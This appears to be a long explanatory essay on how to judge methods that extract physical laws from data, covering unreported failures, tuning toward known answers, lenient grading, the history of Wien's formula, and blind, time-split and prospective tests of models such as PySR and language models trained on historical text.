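Suppose the makers tried 40 laws but reported only 20, and the method returned wrong formulas for all 20 that they left out. Its recovery rate would then be 18 of 40, or 45%, instead of 90%. If one new dataset in five contains a law, and the method proposes false laws for 30% of lawless datasets, as in the earlier test, then its predictive value (the share of its proposed formulas that are correct) falls from 41% to about 20%.

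Failed attempts can go unreported without anyone being dishonest. When a program can't find Newton's law in planetary data, its makers look for a bug, because they know the law is there. If they find one, they rerun the program and forget the failure. If they don't, they may well move on to a law the program finds more easily. Few people would think either failure worth publishing.

The same thing can happen across teams. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) gives the example of ten teams that try the same promising idea. Two find that it beats existing methods and publish. The other eight find that it doesn't and publish nothing, so readers see only the two successes.

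No study seems to have measured how often researchers leave out failed rediscoveries. *Position* (2024), a paper urging machine-learning researchers to publish negative results, names a 2015 pilot study as the first work to formalize publication bias in research on computational methods. The available measurements of unreported results come from other fields.

In psychology, some journals offer Registered Reports, a format in which the journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers and in 44% of 71 Registered Reports. If the true rate of success were 44% and journals published every success, they would have to publish only about 3% of the failures to reach 96%. This estimate is probably too simple, because researchers may save their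 riskier ideas for Registered Reports, and some failures in standard papers probably turned into successes during the analysis. But it is hard to explain away the whole gap.

A closer case is the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods can. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the two. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better than the standard method, and only 4 reported that it did worse. Of the 76, 60 (79%) had used a weak comparison. Some compared a quick, rough answer from machine learning with a slow, precise one from the standard method, which can also give quick, rough answers. Others used a standard method much slower than the best available. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better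 standard methods, which outperformed machine learning in seven. One program that had been reported as 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

McGreivy and Hakim also examined whether researchers report unfavorable results. Physics-informed neural networks, another way of solving such equations, are well known to be slower than standard methods. In a random sample of 60 articles about these networks, only 8% mentioned speed relative to a standard method in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 80% mentioned relative speed in the abstract. The difference is suspiciously large, though some authors may have thought speed was irrelevant.

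McGreivy and Hakim's figures come from research on solving known equations, while a law-extraction method looks for the equation. They also excluded SINDy, a common method for getting equations out of data, so their figures can't be carried over. Law extraction may be better in one respect, because its published benchmarks include failures. Cranmer reported PySR's failures along with its successes, and so did Kahlmeyer and colleagues. Unreported failures are more likely with papers that present one method and one or two famous laws.

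### Adjusting until the law appears

Someone who sets up a rediscovery test has to choose which variables to supply, how much noise to add, what kind of network to train, which random seed to start from, how heavily to penalize long formulas, and when to stop the search. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In a rediscovery test, the person making them already knows what formula should come out.

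Suppose that a worthless method has a 5% chance of hitting on the right formula by luck in any one setting. If its makers try 20 settings, the chance that at least one gives the law is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Twenty settings is a small number, since two options for each of the six choices above make 64 combinations. The chance of at least one success among 64 is 96%.

Both figures assume that the settings succeed or fail independently. Similar settings tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one success, to as little as 5% if they always do. The 5% is also invented, and it would be much too high for a long formula. If each setting had a 0.01% chance of finding the law by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 would do so would be only 0.2%. So the problem is worst for short laws and for tests in which the choice of inputs and operations leaves few possible formulas.

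Reporting only the setting that worked makes a success much weaker evidence. Suppose a method that really infers laws succeeds in 90% of settings, and a worthless one succeeds by luck in 5%. One success in a setting the makers chose beforehand then favors inference over luck by 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1. If the makers instead try 20 settings and report only that the method found the law, the ratio falls to about 1/0.64, or 1.6 to 1, because a worthless method would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. If they reported all 20 settings and only one had worked, readers would see that this is what luck would produce on average.

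*False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used computer simulations and two experiments to show how serious this problem is in experimental psychology. Psychologists nominally accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Simmons and colleagues concluded that flexibility in collecting, analyzing and reporting data raises this risk so much that in many cases a researcher is more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to find correctly that there is none.

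Flexibility also inflates the scores of methods that do work. Suppose the invented method has ten possible settings, each of which really recovers 75% of laws like the 20 in the test. If the ten results are independent, at least one setting will recover 18 or more of the 20 laws by chance about 62% of the time. The makers could try all ten, keep the best in good faith, and report 90% for a method whose true rate is 75%.

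Besides getting lucky, people who know the answer can steer toward it. For example, they can raise the penalty on length if a formula comes out with an extra term. This may succeed far more often than 5% of the time, but they can't do it on an unexplained dataset.

Some adjustments made in rediscovery tests can also be used when the law is unknown. Lemos and colleagues restarted any training run that stopped with an error about ten times larger than usual. This is harmless because the rule refers to how well the network fits the data, so anyone could apply it without knowing the law. A rule such as "restart until the exponent is 2" would be useless on new data. It is therefore worth asking whether researchers could have made each choice in a rediscovery test without knowing the answer.

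Machine-learning researchers have a related problem called data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews of such errors from many sciences. The reviewers found problems in 53 of 100 papers in neuropsychiatry and in all 62 papers in a radiology review. McGreivy and Hakim give the totals as 294 articles in 17 fields. These rates don't apply to science as a whole, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect trouble there. A rediscovery test can keep training and test data strictly apart and still leak the answer through the person choosing the settings.

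### A failure that reached print

In the best-known published failure, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that learned to predict orbits but did not produce a sensible force law. Their design lets us learn a good deal about what went wrong.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on the true strength of the force in 9,000 simulated two-body systems and had it predict the forces in 1,000 others. They made this fairly easy by including two true values from each of the 1,000 systems in the extra training and by keeping only the predictions for moments that closely resembled cases in the training data.

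PySR then looked for a formula connecting the predicted forces to the true masses and distances. It did this for five samples of 1,000 points each and returned five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. The distance between the bodies doesn't appear in it at all. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier case, in which the network had trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and got another nonsensical formula.

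The study by Lemos and colleagues differed in nearly every part of the design:

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Motions of 31 bodies in the real solar system | 10 million simulated solar systems |
| Mechanics built into the network | Newton's second and third laws | None |
| Source of the forces | Vectors inside the network, which never saw a true force | Predictions, after extra training on true forces |
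| Masses given to PySR | Learned by the network | True values |
| Operations allowed | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine, exponential |

The likely cause is the transformer's poor force predictions, rather than the list of operations. The list did allow implausible force laws, such as ones containing the cosine of a cosine. But with the same operations and good force estimates from the oracle, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The oracle was simple, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases.

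The table doesn't show why the predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues point to the missing laws of motion, which is plausible, but they did not test this by adding those laws to their transformer. The network may also have been too small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* objects that it had 109 million parameters, about four orders of magnitude fewer than the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025, with mostly poor results, but they only gave each model ten force values per solar system in a prompt, without saying that the values were forces. That is a much weaker test than further training, and much stronger models have since appeared.

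For someone with an unexplained dataset, the five formulas are the most useful part of the study. The transformer's forces followed no simple law, but PySR returned a formula every time. Vafa and colleagues could tell the formulas were wrong because they knew Newton's law. Without that knowledge, the main warning would have been the disagreement between formulas from different samples, and anyone who ran the search only once would have missed it.

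Vafa and colleagues also had no reason to hide this failure. They set out to test whether good predictions mean that a network has learned the underlying mechanics, so a negative answer was their main result. Researchers more rarely report that their own method fell short. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) does so in an appendix. Its authors had earlier used symbolic regression to turn part of a neural network, trained to recognize phases of magnetic matter, into a formula. They later tested such formulas on arrangements of spins (the tiny magnets in the material) unlike those in the training data. The formulas had agreed well with the network on familiar data, but they extrapolated poorly. This result is more useful than most published successes because it shows users where the formulas stop working.

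### Keeping count

The simplest remedy is for researchers to say what they tried. Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers, all based on disclosure, and argued that following them would take very little effort. In a rediscovery test, the method's developers would list every law and setting they tried, including those they gave up on.

A method's makers should also report the results for every setting, not just the best. If the ten settings recover between 13 and 18 of the 20 laws, with an average of 15, then 75% is a better guide than 90% for someone who can't tell which setting suits a new dataset. If the makers have a rule for choosing the setting that doesn't depend on knowing the correct law, such as picking the one with the lowest error on held-back data, they should report the score that rule achieves.

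*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* argues that journals could not publish every negative result separately, and that large comparison studies are a sensible place to report them. McGreivy and Hakim recommend Registered Reports for machine learning, which would remove the reward for finding a positive result.

A stricter remedy is to fix the whole protocol before collecting any results. Zhang (2026) did this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tested three language models rather than a law-extraction method. The models were given everyday descriptions of events in worlds with unfamiliar physics and asked to work out the rules, restate them precisely and make predictions. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, Decay World, every measurable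 quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

For each world, Zhang wrote a file containing the prompts, the criteria for passing, the scripts for judging the answers and some predictions about the results. Zhang then computed a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and set up an automatic check that uses the hash to reject any edit. Correcting a mistake means creating a new version and leaving the old one in place.

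Each model had five attempts at each world, and Zhang lists the outcome of every one. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World. Leaving out Decay World would have raised the reported pass rate from 27% (12 of 45) to 40% (12 of 30). The locked file also preserved a wrong prediction, which would otherwise have been easy to misremember. Zhang had expected models in Decay World to fail mostly by inventing a hidden quantity like energy, but only one of the eight failures at the rule-finding stage was of this kind.

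Even so, the two scores of 6 come from a later round of testing. In the original round on the force-and-velocity world, GPT-5.5 failed every time on how well it organized its rules. Zhang then added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules with links between them, and pass rates rose in both of the first two worlds. The paper discloses this, but its abstract gives only the final numbers. Researchers can still try again under a locked protocol, but anyone who checks the record can see the extra attempts. Zhang kept that record in the study's own repository, and an owner can rewrite a repository's history, so a registry run by someone else would be stronger proof of what came first.

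Fixing everything in advance still allows the tinkering a new method needs to work, as long as it is done on different laws. Udrescu and Tegmark kept their 20 harder formulas out of the tinkering, and the makers of the invented method could likewise report only the score on laws they had not used for it.

### The reply that a demonstration only shows what is possible

Researchers who publish a single rediscovery may answer that they claimed only that a method of this kind can find a law like this one, without claiming a success rate. On this view, one success proves the claim, however many failures came before it. Similarly, a single flight was enough to show that a heavier-than-air machine could fly, regardless of how many earlier attempts had crashed.

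This reply is partly right. Early work on a new kind of method should be free to show that the idea is worth pursuing, and it would be silly to demand a thousand test laws first. But even this modest claim needs a count of the attempts, though a much shorter one than a success rate would need. A flight is hard to achieve by luck, whereas a formula can come out right because someone tried enough settings or steered the search toward it. A demonstration shows that the method can *infer* a law only if those explanations are unlikely, and readers can't judge that without knowing how many settings the makers tried.

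If a demonstration shows only that success is possible, it gives no reason to think that the method's next formula is right, which is what most readers want to infer. A method that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would also show that success is possible. Researchers who rely on this reply should therefore not also describe their result as evidence that the method can be trusted on unknown laws.

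Published failures have the same limit. Vafa and colleagues did not show how often a network that predicts well yields no sensible law. Researchers who set out to show a failure also have little reason to keep adjusting the settings until the method works.

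## Grading a law when there is no answer to compare it with

A full count of attempts doesn't show how generously the makers graded each one. When the invented method returns a formula for a known law, they can check it against a textbook. For an unexplained dataset, they can only look for signs that the formula is right, such as consistent units or a good fit to data the method hasn't seen. These signs are less reliable than a textbook, so the makers can grade the method most accurately on known laws, where its answers matter least. They also often grade formulas for known laws leniently, in ways that require having the answer.

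### Credit for a known law

In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023), Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues tested their program AI-Hilbert on 17 known results, including Kepler's third law. The user gives AI-Hilbert background theory written as polynomial equations, such as Newton's law of gravitation and the definition of a center of mass, along with any available data. The program looks for a formula that fits the data and follows from the equations. The researchers compared it with four programs that use only data, usually ten points with 1% noise.

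Their results come to this:

| Program | Correct | Correct up to constants | Missed | Which formula counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Hilbert | 17 | 0 | 0 | The one it returned |
| PySR | 4 | 6 | 7 | Its own first choice |
| Bayesian Machine Scientist | 0 | 9 | 8 | Its own first choice |
| AI-Descartes | 2 | 10 | 5 | Any in its list |
| AI Feynman | 0 | 7 | 10 | Any in its list |

Of the four rivals' 38 combined successes, 32 are correct only up to constants. In Compton scattering, for example, a photon bounces off an electron and its wavelength grows by h/(mc) × (1 − cos θ), where h is Planck's constant, m the electron's mass, c the speed of light and θ the angle of the bounce. The rivals found k × (1 − cos θ), where k is a fitted number. This deserves credit, because h, m and c are the same in every measurement and no program could separate them using the data alone. But a physicist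 who didn't know the formula would still have to work out that k contains the electron's mass, which is much of what makes the law interesting.

The same grade covers formulas with small numerical errors, such as 1.001 where the textbook has 1. Graders can round this off because they know the answer. Someone looking for an unknown law can't be sure whether 1.001 is 1 with some noise or a real difference from 1.

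AI-Hilbert's own grades also depend a little on knowing the answer. For the power that an oscillating charge radiates, it returned

4.0P − 16.76 q²w⁴x² = 0

where q is the charge, w its frequency and x the size of its swing. The textbook formula is P = (4π/3) q²w⁴x². Dividing 16.76 by 4 gives 4.19, which is 4π/3 to two decimal places, and Cory-Wright and colleagues counted this as a full recovery. People who have seen the textbook will recognize 4.19 at once, while others would have to go back through the background theory to find out where it came from.

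The rule for counting a success, in the last column of the table, matters more. PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist had to rank the right formula first, while AI-Descartes and AI Feynman only had to include it somewhere in their lists. AI-Descartes normally ranks its candidates by checking them against background theory, but Cory-Wright and colleagues ran only the part that generates them. So its 12 successes show that it can generate the right formula, whereas PySR's 10 show that it can also choose it from the candidates, as anyone with an unexplained dataset must.

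### Choosing from the list

Suppose that, for the invented method too, a law counted as recovered whenever the right formula was anywhere in the method's list. Its expected recovery rate on new laws, after allowing for their difficulty, was 62.5%. If the right formula comes first in only half of those recoveries, the method's top formula is right for 0.5 × 62.5%, or about 31%, of new laws.

The predictive value falls too. If one new dataset in five contains a law and the false-proposal rate is 30%, as before, the method proposes 44 formulas per 100 datasets. On average, 12.5 of these (28%) would be right if it always chose correctly from its lists, but about 6 (14%) are right if it chooses correctly half the time.

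Huang and colleagues measured how well a language model chooses among its own formulas. They used the real-data half of SciLaws-Bench, which has no hidden answers, and graded each formula on fit and scientific validity. Fit measures how well the formula predicts held-back data, on a scale where the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Scientific validity is the share of checks the formula passes, such as whether it stays positive or rises when it should. The checks are drawn from published papers. A formula scores zero for validity if it hides a lookup table or has too many fitted constants.

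GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem 20 times. The same model then chose among the formulas, first within groups of five and then among the four winners. It had the problem and the training data but no grades. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 points for validity. The scores of the model's chosen formulas rose by less than 2 points on either measure.

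In 60% of the groups of five, the model rejected a formula that was at least as good as the one it chose on both measures and better on one. This is poor, though not necessarily worse than chance. At least one formula in any five is not beaten in this way, so a random choice could be beaten up to 80% of the time.

These results have two limits. The best available scores come from picking the winner with the held-back data, which no user could do, so some of the gap would remain even for an excellent judge. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the weakest of the fourteen models in the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues compared the best-fitting formula each model tried during a single attempt with the one it submitted, the gap was 14 points for GPT-5.4-mini but only 3 to 4 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several weaker models tried formulas about as good as those of the leading models but submitted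 worse ones. A test that credits a model for any formula in its list would hide this difference, which is one of the main things a user needs to know.

### How Wien's formula looked right

The history of physics has a good example of a wrong formula that passed most of the available checks. A hot body gives off radiation, and the amount at each frequency depends on its temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed that, for an ideal body that absorbs all the light reaching it, the amount is proportional to ν³e^(−x). Here ν is the frequency and x = hν/kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In 1900 Max Planck proposed ν³/(e^x − 1) instead, which physicists still accept. The two formulas differ only by the "minus 1", and dividing Wien's by Planck's gives

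e^(−x) × (e^x − 1) = 1 − e^(−x)

The error in Wien's formula therefore depends only on x. For a body at 1,500 K, it works out as follows:

| x | Wavelength at 1,500 K | Wien's formula is too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 micrometers | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1.9 micrometers | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.8 micrometers | 14% |
| 1 | 9.6 micrometers | 37% |
| 0.2 | 48 micrometers | 82% |

A body at this temperature is brightest at about 1.9 micrometers, where Wien's formula is almost exactly right. Physicists saw how badly it failed only after a group in Berlin measured at much longer wavelengths in 1900.

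Now suppose someone had given a symbolic regression program the measurements with x above 5 and 1% noise. The program would have had no good reason to prefer Planck's formula, because the difference is smaller than the noise and Wien's formula is shorter. The other usual checks would not have helped much:

| Sign that a formula is right | Wien's formula before the measurements of 1900 |
|---|---|
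| It fits held-back data | Yes, if those data are also at short wavelengths |
| It is short | Yes, shorter than the right formula |
| Its units are consistent | Yes |
| It behaves sensibly outside the measured range | Doubtful |
| It follows from accepted theory | Apparently, since Planck had published a derivation in 1899 |

The one doubtful entry is about very high temperatures. According to Wien's formula, the radiation at any given wavelength approaches a ceiling as the body gets hotter. Lord Rayleigh wrote in 1900 that he found this hard to accept. His objection was a good reason to measure at long wavelengths, though it couldn't show what the right formula was.

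Derivation from theory is the strongest of these signs when the theory is right. AI-Hilbert returns a proof with each formula that follows from its background theory, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying out polynomials. But the proof shows only that the formula follows from the theory. In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues included a false assumption, that light from a moving source picks up the source's speed. The program used clock measurements to reject it and arrived at Einstein's formula for how moving clocks slow down. This is an impressive use of data to correct theory, but they had told the program to drop either the false assumption or one particular true one. Physicists in 1899 had no such hint about which of their assumptions was wrong.

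### Fit in recent tests

The same problem appears in Huang and colleagues' data on protons. The task was to find a formula for how a measure of the proton's electric charge distribution changes with the momentum transferred to it in a collision. The 37 training points had squared momentum values up to 1.83 (in standard units), and the held-back points ran from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several kinds of formula that all fitted the training data about equally well, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. It submitted one that declined smoothly and passed every validity check. Its fit ranked third among the fourteen models, eight of which scored zero for fit, but it predicted the held-back points less accurately than the best published formula.

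A formula can also fit well because it includes a spurious feature. On a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of any model. The formula had a second peak at an energy where the data show none, and it passed only two of the five validity checks.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the better-fitting of two formulas was also the more valid one, using all 9,279 pairs of submissions to the same problem that differed in fit. It was more valid in 53.6% of pairs, counting a tie in validity as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the gap in fit was at least 40 points, the figure rose to 66.4%.

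The 53.6% probably slightly understates the connection between fit and scientific plausibility, because each list of validity checks is short, so ties are likely, and every tie pulls the figure toward 50%. The checks come from published work, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks may not cover every scientific requirement. A more serious problem in the search for new laws is that a correct formula could fail a check if the published understanding is wrong. Even so, a user who picks the better-fitting of two formulas shouldn't expect it to be much more plausible scientifically.

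Huang and colleagues also compared how well models fit the real data with how well they recovered the altered laws in their simulators. The two scores had a correlation of 0.83 across the fourteen models, but only 0.06 across problems within GPT-6's results. The weak correlation is not surprising, because the two scores come from different tasks. Still, it suggests that a model's average fit can help in choosing a model but is of little help in deciding which of its formulas to believe.

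### Testing the formula instead of the method

Because these signs are so unreliable, it may be better to test the method's formulas directly than to ask whether the method can be trusted. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends this approach for neural networks. Many philosophers worry that scientists can't justify a network's output because nobody can follow how the network produced it. Duede replies that this matters only if scientists present the output itself as a finding. They can instead use it to decide which hypothesis to pursue, then justify the hypothesis in another way. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they defend them.

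His first example is from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's signature, a number from algebra, was connected to its geometry. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then found that three of the measurements affected its predictions most. Mathematicians used these three to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. Their first conjecture held on large sets of knots but had counterexamples, so they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't use the network, so readers can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

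This argument suits law extraction well because the output is a formula, which anyone can read and test without knowing how the program found it. If a formula predicts something surprising and an experiment confirms it, the method's record on textbook laws hardly matters, just as our confidence in Kepler's laws doesn't depend on how often he was right about other things.

An experiment doesn't settle a law the way a proof settles a conjecture. Wien's formula passed experimental tests for several years before later measurements contradicted it. How strongly a passed test supports a formula depends partly on how likely the formula was to be right beforehand, which in turn depends on how reliable the method that produced it is.

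Suppose an independent test passes 95% of correct formulas and 5% of wrong ones (these numbers, like those for the method, are invented). If the method recovers 90% of new laws, 18 of its 44 formulas are correct. The test passes about 17 correct formulas and 1 wrong one, so about 93% of those that pass are correct. If the method recovers only 31%, about 6 of the 44 are correct. The test then passes about 6 correct formulas and 2 wrong ones, so only 76% of those that pass are correct. A formula that passes the test therefore deserves less confidence if it came from the worse method. With a proof, the chance of passing a wrong conjecture is close to zero, so the method makes almost no difference. Duede's argument is therefore strongest in his mathematical example.

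Reliability also affects the cost of finding a right law. The average number of formulas tested to find one is 1 divided by the predictive value, which is about 2.4 at 41% and about 7 at 14%. Seven tests are manageable if each takes an afternoon on a computer. If each needs a new particle detector or a ten-year medical study, few people would pay for them, and those who did would want to know the method's record first. Duede says that a network's accuracy on held-back data is enough to guide which ideas to pursue, so he doesn't claim that scientists can ignore a method's record. A rediscovery score could also guide that choice, but only if it predicts how often the method's new formulas are right.

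Users can find more laws per experiment by keeping the whole list of candidate formulas instead of picking one. A single measurement can often test every candidate at once if it is made where their predictions differ most. For the proton, one accurate measurement near 5.85 would have ruled out most of the formulas that GPT-5.4-mini tried. Suppose one experiment is enough to test a whole list from the invented method. Testing all 44 lists would then take 44 experiments and find about 12.5 laws on average, or one for every 3.5 experiments. Testing only the method's first choices would take the same 44 experiments and find about 6. When one experiment can test a whole list, the right grade is the lenient one, which counts a law as recovered if it is anywhere in the list.

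That works only when the user can take measurements in a new place. An astronomer studying a single supernova or an economist with fifty years of records may not be able to. They have to choose a formula from the list using the data they already have, so the relevant grade for them is how often the method ranks the right formula first.

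## Running blind, time-split and prospective tests

A measurement in a new place tests one formula, and a user who can't make that measurement has to rely on the method's record. That record is better evidence if nobody could have used the answers to produce it. Testers can arrange this in three ways, each stricter than the last. In a time-split test, the method gets only what people knew before a certain date and has to produce something they found later. In a blind test, somebody knows the answer, but the people who run the method don't. In a prospective test, nobody knows the answer until the method has given its own.

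### Sending a method back in time

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether an AI system trained on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Einstein Test, which five researchers proposed in May 2026, sets out how to run such an experiment:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, leaving out all later knowledge. The system may train on this collection, and the testers check that it learns from nothing else.
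3. The testing team gives the system the problem that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. Experts act as research assistants. When the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result if scientists of the period could have obtained it.

The run ends when the system claims success, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better than it.

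A well-run Einstein Test rules out recall, because the answer appears in none of the text the system was given. Developers also can't easily adjust the system until it produces the right answer, because they don't know which breakthrough the committee will choose.

Hints are harder to keep out, because the people who write the problem know the solution. The proposal warns against an inadvertent "guiding hand", but one of its own examples contains a hint. It suggests asking a system with the knowledge of 1905 to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, and physicists looked for it because relativity predicted it, so the question reveals part of the answer.

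The proposers hope that success on past breakthroughs would signal potential success on future ones, on the principle that the past is the best predictor of the future. They leave open how many breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce. Like every other rediscovery test, theirs depends on the unknown cases being like the known ones. A time split makes the cases more realistic, since the system faces a problem as it looked before anyone had solved it. But the committee can choose only from discoveries that people went on to make, so the sample excludes laws that nobody has found in the century since.

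A time split can also supply a control with a known outcome, which textbook tests lack. A method given only the planets known in 1845 will probably return Bode's law, as PySR did, and the discovery of Neptune a year later counts against that law. Similarly, the radiation measurements available in 1899 favor Wien's formula. A tester who includes such cases can use later history to count false proposals as well as recoveries.

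### Models trained only on old text

For a program like PySR, a time split mostly means withholding later data and not letting people who know the answer choose the settings. Existing language models have been trained on text about relativity, so testers have to train a new one on old documents. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The training text for Michael Hla's GPT-1900 stops at 1900.

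These models aren't useful for an Einstein Test if later knowledge has leaked into their training text. So Luo and colleagues built a leakage test from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025, and used it in two ways.

They first measured how surprising each event was to a model by the number of bits per byte the model needed to encode a description of the event and its year. For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates, while for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed flat. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise when they gave Talkie nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. These averages show that the cutoffs are broadly real, but a few leaked documents would hardly change them.

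Luo and colleagues then asked the models what each event was and when it happened. They dropped questions that contained a year and kept the 1,744 that a modern model could answer. The same modern model graded the answers. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information beyond what was in the question. The relaxed rule required only the correct information.

| Model | Text ends | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events "recalled", strict | Later events "recalled", relaxed |
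|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The low leakage rates have to be compared with how well the models recall earlier events. TypewriterLM recalled one of 1,168 later events, or 0.1%. If its training text had covered later events as thoroughly as earlier ones, it would have recalled about 72, so the filtering clearly worked. But it recalled only one in sixteen events from its own period, so its training text could have covered many later events without the test revealing it. Talkie scored zero under the strict rule, yet Levine and colleagues report that it knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

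Asking about famous events is also the wrong way to check a model for leaked physics. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. The catalog may list a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1920s can pass a filter set at 1913. Discoveries are most likely to appear in scientific journals, which are long-running periodicals and can be misdated in the same way. Anyone running an Einstein Test on relativity should therefore check for leaks by asking the model about relativity and closely related topics.

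Later knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers, and they accept that this inevitably introduces anachronisms into its behavior. Luo and colleagues restricted their training answers much more tightly, to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function words, though they still used Claude to write some of the questions.

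The bigger obstacle now is that the models are weak. On a multiple-choice test of easy grade-school science, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a small modern model. If TypewriterLM failed to discover relativity, that would show almost nothing about language models in general. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems people now use for research.

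### Asking a modern model to forget

It would be much cheaper to take the best current model and tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three models follow this instruction. For the two kinds of question below, it used only questions that the models answered correctly without the instruction, so a failure meant that the model had used information it had been told to ignore.

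A plain instruction worked on GPT-4o 65% of the time when the question was directly about something that changed after the cutoff. When the later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question, GPT-4o chose the right answer for the earlier date 51% of the time. Telling it to think step by step reduced this to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads the model to recall related later facts. Their own prompts, which make the model restate its cutoff and recall dated facts before answering, raised GPT-4o's score on these questions to 66%, and the best result for any of the three models was 71%.

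Discovery resembles the harder kind of question. Knowing about relativity affects which clues look important and which experiments seem worth doing, even if nobody asks the model about relativity by name. Discovery also takes a lot of reasoning, which made GPT-4o's leakage worse. Newer models may follow the instruction better than these three, but testers would have trouble confirming it, because a model may use later physics without mentioning it.

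### Findings that are newer than the model

Another way to get a time split is to test an existing model on findings published after its training data ended. Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations. A model starts with the paper's general topic, proposes a line of inquiry and a study, receives a result, and continues until it draws conclusions. Another model compares these conclusions with the paper's. Cui then split the papers by whether they came out before or after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five models Cui lists, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the later papers, while DeepSeek-R1 did not.

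Cui concludes that part of the models' apparent skill is memory. This is plausible, but 30 papers is a small number to split in two, and Cui acknowledges that the cutoff dates are uncertain. The later papers might also be harder. Testers could check whether memory or difficulty explains the gap by comparing models on the same paper. According to Cui's list, GPT-5's training data end in September 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in January 2025, so a paper from November 2024 is new to GPT-5 but may be familiar to Gemini. If memory is the cause, Gemini should have an advantage over GPT-5 on that paper that it lacks on papers new to both.

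In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) took two open models whose original training data ended in mid-2024 and trained them further on materials from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. They tested the models on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The models had to name each material's exact chemical formula from a set of elements, some required properties and the positions of the atoms without their identities.

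The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose from none to all, the percentage of later materials that one model named in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 21% to 28%. The other model showed the same trend. So did an experiment on predicting DNA edits, although its test examples were a random sample instead of a later one.

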